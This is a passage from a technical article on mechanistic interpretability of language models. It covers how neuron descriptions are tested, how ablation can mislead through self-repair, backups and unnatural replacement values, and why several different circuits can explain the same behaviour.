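The second test, simulation, is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues ablate the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replace its activations with simulated ones, token by token. The simulator uses only the description and covers the range where the neuron is strongly active. On average, the simulated activations undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone. If ablating a neuron did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be undone, a score of 73 percent would mean undoing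 about 58. Unlike a correlation, this measure gives most weight to the tokens where the model depends on the neuron.

In the third test, a model used each neuron's description to write text that would activate the neuron. These texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most strongly, though a description could do this and still omit a weaker mode.

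All three tests concern when the neuron fires and how strongly. The simulation test uses the real write vector and the real downstream neurons for everything else, so a description that never mentioned them could score just as well. Evidence of how a neuron affects later computation comes from the subcircuits, and showing that a description captures this effect requires a separate test.

### Neurons that keep working together

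Another team at Goodfire looked for roles by finding neurons that often matter on the same prompts. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, they ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and recorded the five neurons in each layer with the highest attribution to the next token. They linked two neurons if both were recorded on the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict, then searched the network for tightly linked groups.

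One group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without these neurons its top choice is "crucial". Removing the group greatly changed the predictions on a random sample of prompts ending in "an". The researchers also tried keeping only the group and four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompt. This removed nearly all the other 86,000 neurons in those six layers, but the predictions hardly changed.

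The method wasn't designed to look for articles, so the group is better evidence of a role than one found by searching for a known rule. A label based on the texts that activate the group might have been "the word *an*", which leaves out what the neurons do in response. But groups this clear don't account for most of the model's behaviour. On 10.3 percent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer.

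### Predicting which feature will steer the model

If downstream connections reveal a unit's role, they should help researchers predict the effect of changing it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tested this at Anthropic with learned features. They began with the question "What is the color of grass?", which activates two features that both look like "green". The two activate on similar texts and promote similar tokens, but only one of them changes the answer from "Green" to "Red" when inhibited.

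The feature that changes the answer connects to downstream features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second feature connects mainly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes for colours on web pages. The researchers therefore tried inhibiting the second feature when asking for the hex value of green, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

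The downstream features were found using virtual weights adjusted for how features activate together, because many large virtual weights connect features that never interact.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature had an effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and the researchers scored the position of the correct one:

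normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

With four candidates, first place scores 0, second place 0.33 and last place 1. Guessing at random would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

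Claude was only slightly better than chance at identifying the correct feature from activating texts alone. Adding the tokens a feature directly promotes made almost no difference, while adding its downstream features helped more. Even with all of this information, Claude often did not rank the correct feature first.

Because the researchers chose groups that looked alike, the standard descriptions do badly by design, and the test doesn't show how often they would mislead someone in ordinary work. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They expect the approach to extend to any component that a vector in the residual stream can describe. A neuron qualifies because it has a write vector, but they tested the approach only on learned features.

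## Why can switching a neuron off give the wrong answer?

Ablating a neuron can leave the output unchanged even if that neuron produced all of it. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and C, and C is a backup for A:

C = ReLU(2 − A)

output = A + C

| Experiment | A | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A ablated, C free to respond | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A ablated, C held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
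| C ablated | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's direct effect is 2 because the whole output came from A. Its total effect is 0 because the network gives the same output on this input without A. A neuron can therefore contribute to an output even when the network doesn't need it to. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would find no effect for either neuron, although ablating both removes the entire output.

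### Self-repair in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the layer's total effect on the top token's logit was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers.

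After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together reversed about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and had earlier been proposed as the explanation.

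In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

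Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, the model might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so no single correction factor can convert a total effect into a direct one.

Normalisation accounts for part of this repair. Ablating a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the divisor falls by 2 percent. The remaining 9.5 becomes about 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

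Individual neurons can also compensate when a head is switched off. In the last MLP layer of Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases studied, but which neuron this was varied by prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16 percent of the tokens, so researchers can't simply check a fixed list of backup neurons.

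### Backups and counterweights

Many neurons that appear to repair the damage from an ablation have only stopped cancelling part of the ablated neuron's effect, without taking over its role. Suppose neuron A adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron, N, always subtracts 70 percent of what A adds, so together they add 0.6. Ablating A removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.6 although A's direct effect is 2. The 1.4 difference looks like repair but is the amount N no longer subtracts.

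Such opposition is common even when no neuron has been switched off. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what different layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers partly reversed each other's additions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 or Phi.

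In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general is the release of a connection that was already active. They asked four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on one statement to those on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how later neurons and other components responded.

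Of the 81 components that could respond, 68 followed a roughly straight line, whereas a component that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then rise. Of those 68, 52 moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons and 16 moved in the same direction. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the responses at two settings in between fairly well.

This is good evidence against a mechanism that detects damage, but weaker evidence against backups. Ahmad and colleagues call any component that moves against the main neurons a counterweight, and C would qualify because it rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 as A falls from 2 to 0. But when nothing is ablated, C contributes nothing, while N opposes A. The study also covers only one task and components chosen for their association with words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for neurons in general.

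The "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small is an example closer to C. Three attention heads copy the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablated all three, and the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads, which had already been helping, increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those eight at their normal outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57.

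Both kinds of response can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve the name in GPT-2 XL. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Increased support from other components provided 0.51 of this, reduced opposition provided 0.32, and normalisation accounted for most of the rest.

They also compared six Pythia models on the same task, estimating the effect of an ablation that removes a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 logits. One reason is that the largest model's opposing heads were weaker before the ablation, so reducing their opposition could make up for less of the loss. Single ablations may therefore be less misleading in larger models, but this is only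 one task, and current models can be much larger than 12 billion parameters.

### Replacement values that never occur

An ablation can also put a model into a state that no text would produce. Suppose two neurons have activations (1, 0) on one prompt and (0, 1) on another, and the sum of their squares never exceeds 1 in normal running. Patching the second neuron's value from the second prompt into the first gives (1, 1), a combination that never occurs normally because its squares sum to 2, even though each value occurs separately. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting like this one, enough patching is certain to produce such combinations. It also shows that common intervention methods produce them in practice.

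Replacing an activation with zero can be particularly misleading. Rushing and Nanda found a last-layer attention head in Pythia-160M that could have this problem. Removing it could raise the correct token's logit even when the head's output had been adding to that logit. No attention or MLP layer came after this head, so the increase had to come from normalisation.

Ahmad and colleagues put different replacements on a common scale, which they call the dose. For a neuron and a pair of prompts,

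dose = 2 × (midpoint − replacement) / (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt)

The midpoint is halfway between the two activations. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 is a full swap. The imagined plural detector from earlier had activations of 0.2 at "key" and 3 at "keys", so its midpoint is 1.6:

| Replacement | Dose at "key" | Dose at "keys" |
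|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.14 | −1.14 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Patched | −1 | −1 |

Zero ablation slightly strengthens the singular signal in the first sentence and more than reverses the plural signal in the second. Averaging the results over both sentences would mix two very different interventions.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a test for unnatural values, which flags any replacement more than about two standard deviations from the average of the component's normal activations. A flagged replacement counts as harmful if its effect is at least 10 percent of the original difference between the two prompts. But the test relies on normal activations clustering around their average. The plural detector's mean of 1.6 would pass with a distance of 0, even though the neuron doesn't take that value in either sentence.

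The choice of replacement value may matter less for whole circuits of neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that neuron circuits found with RelP had an average necessity of 0.50 with zero ablation and 0.45 with mean ablation. The difference was larger in two Llama 3.2 3B models, where switching from zero to mean ablation lowered necessity from 0.49 to 0.36 and from 0.48 to 0.39.

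### Joint effects

Neurons can share a job without any of them being a pure backup. One example is the six-neuron "an" group described earlier. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, researchers removed every possible combination of the six, with nearly all the other neurons in those layers already switched off. They measured the change in the output with KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same.

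| Neurons removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The two whose joint removal did most damage | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The effects of removing each neuron on its own add up to almost nothing. Yet keeping only one of them, neuron 11888 of layer 14, gives a divergence of 0.68, so that neuron can perform most of the group's function by itself. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

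Removing a neuron and restoring it can also give different answers. Take two neurons that are both at 2 in the normal run:

| How the neurons combine | Output | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(2, A + B) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both are needed: ReLU(A + B − 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing neurons one at a time misses those that can replace each other. Restoring them one at a time can reveal these, but misses neurons that work only together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task. Restoring one of the heads that copy the name raised the correct name's lead by 2.58, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.29. Heads that help detect the repeated name had large effects when removed and almost none when restored.

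How much the two methods disagree depends on the prompts. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the two methods' rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the names task, where the prompts differ more, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

Ablating more components can even do less damage. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the correct name's lead by 3.68, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the lead when the circuit is intact, but they shift the output toward the wrong name once the circuit is ablated, so ablating them as well raises the lead by 1.08.

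### Neurons that rescale the stream

Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through normalisation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which are in the last layer and have large write vectors. These vectors point in directions that the final conversion to logits maps almost to zero, so the neurons directly promote hardly any token. But they make the residual stream larger, which raises the divisor used in normalisation and shrinks all the logits.

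For example, suppose the only two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, and a neuron doubles the divisor. The logits become 2 and 1. The first token is still the model's top prediction, but the model's confidence in it falls from 88 to 73 percent.

To test this, the researchers mean-ablated six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones in GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens, with the divisor either free to change or frozen. Freezing it removed much of the effect of ablating the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

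Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the divisor during ablations because changes in it can mask a head's contribution. This makes sense for finding which token a component promotes, but it hides an entropy neuron's effect. RelP also freezes the divisor, so it attributes almost no effect to these neurons. Measuring the effect with the divisor frozen and again with it free to change separates a neuron's influence on the choice of token from its influence on confidence.

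### Waking a dormant pathway

Patching a direction, instead of a single neuron, can produce an effect through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens. Suppose a vector has two numbers:

- The first is 1 for "key" and −1 for "keys", but nothing later in the model uses it.
- The second is 0 for both, but would change the verb if it were different.

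The vector is therefore (1, 0) for "key" and (−1, 0) for "keys", and it does not affect the choice of verb. We can use the formula from the agreement study to swap only the part along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The difference between the vectors is (−2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding that to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The second number is no longer 0, so the verb changes. The diagonal appears to carry grammatical number, but it only combines the first number, which differs between the two words without affecting the verb, with the second, which can affect the verb but is 0 for both words.

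Swapping the whole vector reveals the error, because the result is (−1, 0) and the verb stays the same. In the agreement study, swapping the attention head's whole output worked almost as well as swapping the trained direction, which makes this explanation unlikely there. Patching a single neuron can also activate a dormant pathway. If two neurons normally cancel along some direction, changing only one leaves a signal that later neurons may use.

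In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest, since Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching directions and examine what further evidence would make it trustworthy. The example above shows that the error is possible, but not how often it occurs.

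### Checks on an ablation result

The easiest check is to try several replacement values, which can reveal that a result depends on using zero or an unnatural average. This check wouldn't reveal C, the backup neuron from the start of this section, because A + C equals 2 for every value of A between 0 and 2.

Comparing A's direct effect of 2 with its total effect of 0 would reveal the problem but not its cause. To find the cause, researchers can ablate A again while holding suspected backups, opposing neurons or the divisor at their normal values. If the output falls further when one of them is held fixed, its response was masking part of the damage.

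Restoring a neuron as well as removing it helps distinguish neurons that can replace each other from neurons that work only together. To test A this way, we have to start from a run with both A and C off, because if C can respond, the output is already 2 and restoring A changes nothing.

Joint ablation is more direct, but the researcher has to know which neurons to ablate together. To find them, Gong and colleagues measure each candidate's effect with the main components present and again with them ablated, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. C's effect would grow from 0 to 2, while an irrelevant neuron's would stay at 0. On the names task, this ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

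The search takes two runs per candidate, or about 918,000 runs for all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A version that estimates both effects from gradients did almost as well on attention heads and would take much less compute. It is less certain to work for neurons, because gradient estimates can be much less accurate for MLPs.

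## Can several different pathways explain the same behaviour equally well?

More than one circuit for the same behaviour can pass every test in the previous sections. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if data can in principle determine its value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network that fails this standard. The input X is 0 or 1, neurons A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. To test a circuit, we hold every neuron outside it at 0:

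| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits give the same outputs on ordinary inputs, and choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is right, because A and B are the same size. Forcing the neurons to new values does settle it, because only the circuit with both neurons predicts both results. In a large model, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing circuits.

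### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first listed every possible circuit and ran each one without the rest of the network. Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each of these 85 by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted their activations. They found about 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

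They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that might carry out the intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if replacing those neurons' values with values from another input changed the network's output exactly as changing the matching step would change the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

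The 159 matches are the more troubling result, because they passed a test based on interventions. Some of the 45,000 interpretations hardly differ. In one circuit the researchers list, a neuron takes input from two others, labelled NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only when both are 0). The neuron is an OR gate under one interpretation and a copy of the NAND neuron under another. These two interpretations differ only when NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input can produce. Other interpretations set the threshold between "on" and "off" at a different activation, which changes what the neuron computes on real inputs.

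As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for a huge number of tasks, so its count could be lower than its size suggests, but we can't tell from toy networks how much lower.

### Rival circuits in language models

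In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, each of the two circuits gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one on every test prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections between attention heads and MLP layers, but shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the connections found in either circuit. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

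Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many. But their test only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. With another search method, a stricter test allowed less variation between circuits. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6 percent under a requirement like theirs, and 34 percent when the circuits had to reproduce the model's full output probabilities.

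The circuits also had more in common than their overlap suggests. Three connections alone gave the right answer 86.7 percent of the time. When the researchers excluded all three, their search found no good circuit for the whole task, although it found separate ones for its two sentence patterns.

For neurons, the closest evidence comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). The paper follows up an example in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters similar questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question, in this case who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate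 answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B and eight in Llama 3.2 1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

The model may still have had only one mechanism. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, and patching any of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. Patching any four then changes the answer, so three separate groups of four all pass, even if the 12 neurons work as one mechanism. The results fit this explanation, since separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the study is a small pilot.

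### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, citing studies that found plausible features, circuits and causal explanations in networks with random weights.

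In the paper's own experiments, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real model did better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did better on the real model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. Even a random network passes on information about the words it receives, so a probe can succeed when the network has computed nothing relevant.

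The comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least this good if the network had learned nothing relevant:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real network's score, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The score could also be a circuit's faithfulness, with the same search run on every network.

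The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which interventions the explanation should predict, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They would then report uncertainty and test the explanation against specific alternatives. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report the whole set.

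Comparing a trained network with random networks helps to rule out false discoveries, but it doesn't help to choose between rival explanations within the trained network, because neurons A and B would both outperform the random baseline.

### How the test affects the verdict

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They point out that the ablation determines the task the circuit must perform. Setting activations outside the circuit to zero, for instance, requires the circuit to supply even the information that is the same on every prompt.

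In another of Yavuz's experiments, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activations barely varied between questions. The model depended on these neurons, but they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular country, which a comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

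The ablation method also affects which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, the automated search described earlier, at the same threshold with two kinds of replacement values. The circuits had about 350 connections when the values came from other prompts and about 2,200 when they were zeros.

A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on whether the test removes components or connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

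Averaging can hide failures too. Suppose the model puts the right answer ahead by 4 logits on one prompt and 1 on another, and a circuit reproduces the first lead but none of the second. The circuit scores 80 percent if its average lead is divided by the model's, but 50 percent if the two prompts' percentages are averaged. A circuit that produces half the model's lead on one prompt and one and a half times the lead on another can average 100 percent while being wrong on both. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size and finds cases where the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduces the model's behaviour less well.

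In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven such choices together on GPT-2 small's names task to find out whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Of 15,840 planned combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. Two randomly chosen statements differed 73 percent of the time. The most common statement pointed to early layers and the second most common to late layers.

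The median overlap between circuits was 4 percent, partly because their sizes were very different. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 200 has an overlap of only 5 percent. A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and looks only at which layers they mainly use. These layers still differed 27 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but not reliably enough to ensure that two analysts would agree. These figures come from a single model and task, and nobody has shown that they apply to larger models.

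### Formal tests and a benchmark

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in it, and it should contain nothing unnecessary. The researchers tested six published circuits. Those built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

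The third expectation is hard to check. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that some common search methods can fail to find a minimal circuit, using a network like this one for inputs between 0 and 1:

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

Suppose a circuit adds three terms, x, −x and x, so its output is x. Removing the first or third term gives 0, and removing the second gives 2x. A search that removes one term at a time would therefore keep all three, even though the first two cancel and the third alone gives the same output. A circuit can therefore be larger than necessary even if removing any single part changes its output.

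*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses private test data to rank the search methods by how faithful their circuits are. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a form of EAP-IG, which scores connections using integrated gradients, performed best on average in the original results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants did particularly well by combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable effects. In the September 2026 comparison described earlier, Matryoshka attribution came first for ranking heads and MLP layers.

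A high rank on the benchmark doesn't guarantee good results on another task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size on a copying task. In models above 160 million parameters, the circuits found by EAP-IG recovered 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while those found by ACDC recovered 79 to 99 percent. A high benchmark score also doesn't show that a circuit is unique, because two circuits with almost no connections in common could both score well.

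### One prompt, one template, one training run

An attribution graph for one prompt describes what the model did on that prompt. A circuit found using a prompt template is meant to describe how the model handles a kind of sentence. A claim about what models learn has to hold across training runs.

Yavuz's neuron groups show that the first kind of claim can be narrow. The subsets with the largest effects on one question also tended to have the largest effects on its rephrasings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But on other two-step questions, the same groups moved the model only 9 to 18 percent of the way to the intermediate answer.

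In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much a connection's effect varies between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often close to half its average, while that of gradient estimates was often larger than their average. They then repeated EAP-IG searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The average overlap between the circuits they found was 0.56 when they resampled prompts from the same dataset, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

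Low overlap can exaggerate the instability of small circuits. Some of Méloux and colleagues' Llama circuits had only about seven connections. If two circuits of that size differ in one connection, they share six of eight distinct connections, an overlap of 0.75. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability doesn't prove that several explanations are equally good, because noisy estimates can cause it.

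Better methods can reduce this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents an estimator whose circuits are at least as stable as EAP-IG's. It also finds that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so averaging over templates may mix several mechanisms. In image models, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 0.95 between circuits its search finds with different random seeds. But a stable method can still miss a valid explanation. In the network with neurons A and B, a search that always tries removing A first will return B every time, even though A is also sufficient.

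Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of rare or common words. In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies had an overlap of 0.37, barely less than the 0.39 between two circuits for the same frequency. Connections that seemed specific to one frequency helped with the others 81 to 97 percent as much. The researchers conclude that the searches were sampling interchangeable versions of one mechanism. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference.

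Mahale disputes that this holds generally, reporting that the circuits for the names task agreed in function hardly more than expected by chance. The two studies are compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search settings fixed and varied the input, while Mahale varied the settings. Whether two circuits are interchangeable therefore has to be tested by running each on the other's prompts.

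Something similar happens with learned features. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of prompts shared only some of their connections, with overlaps of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors built from them were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

Comparing training runs is even harder because neuron numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so neuron 8079 in one run would match neuron 8079 in another only by chance. Researchers have to match components by what they do, and *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) does this for attention heads by comparing their attention scores. It warns against treating a circuit from a model trained on data about a disease as an explanation of the disease, unless the circuit recurs in models trained from other random starting points.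 Even within one run, the main head for subject-verb agreement changed during training.

Learned features add another source of variation, because retraining the autoencoder can change them while the model stays the same. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93 percent of features matched between training runs of an autoencoder with 15 features, but cites a figure of about 30 percent for large autoencoders. Tracing through the model's own neurons avoids this variation.

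### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One answer is that several descriptions can be true at different levels. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses David Marr's three levels: the goal of a computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise argues that interpretations depend on the chosen level of abstraction, so they need not be unique. For example, "the model finds the state and then its capital" and a list of 257 neurons can both correctly describe how the model answers the Dallas question.

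This reply works when one description is a coarser version of the other. It doesn't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues held the level of description constant and still found different algorithms.

Another reply is that an explanation only has to predict and control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two circuits also make the same predictions for every intervention that matters to the user, it doesn't matter in practice which one they choose. But the circuits "A only" and "B only" make the same predictions on every ordinary input and different wrong predictions under intervention. Someone who trusted the first and removed A to stop the behaviour would find that it continued.

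Accurate predictions are therefore enough to support using a circuit to predict the effects of interventions like those already tested. This support becomes more convincing as the tests become more varied, because each new test can rule out rival circuits but can't add any. Accurate predictions are not enough to show that the circuit is how the model works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a circuit that matches the model's outputs from one that matches its internal steps, and they argue that there is a single underlying explanation to find. Even if they are right, we still need evidence that distinguishes that explanation from its rivals.

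| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| These neurons affected this answer | Ablate or patch them, and compare with random neurons |
| They carry information specific to this question | Replace their activations with values from similar questions |
| This circuit can produce the behaviour | Keep only its own connections, and check each prompt separately |
| This is the only such circuit | Search for rivals with little overlap, then find interventions on which they disagree |
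| The circuit handles the task in general | Resample the prompts, and try new templates and natural text |
| Models generally learn this mechanism | Train from several random seeds, and match components by function |

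## Can tracing pathways reveal unsafe or hidden behaviour?

To help someone check whether a model is safe, a traced pathway has to reveal something that the model's text doesn't, but it doesn't have to be the only valid explanation. Researchers hope to use pathways to see reasoning that a model uses but doesn't write down, and to find the cause of a bad output rather than only flag it, as a filter does.

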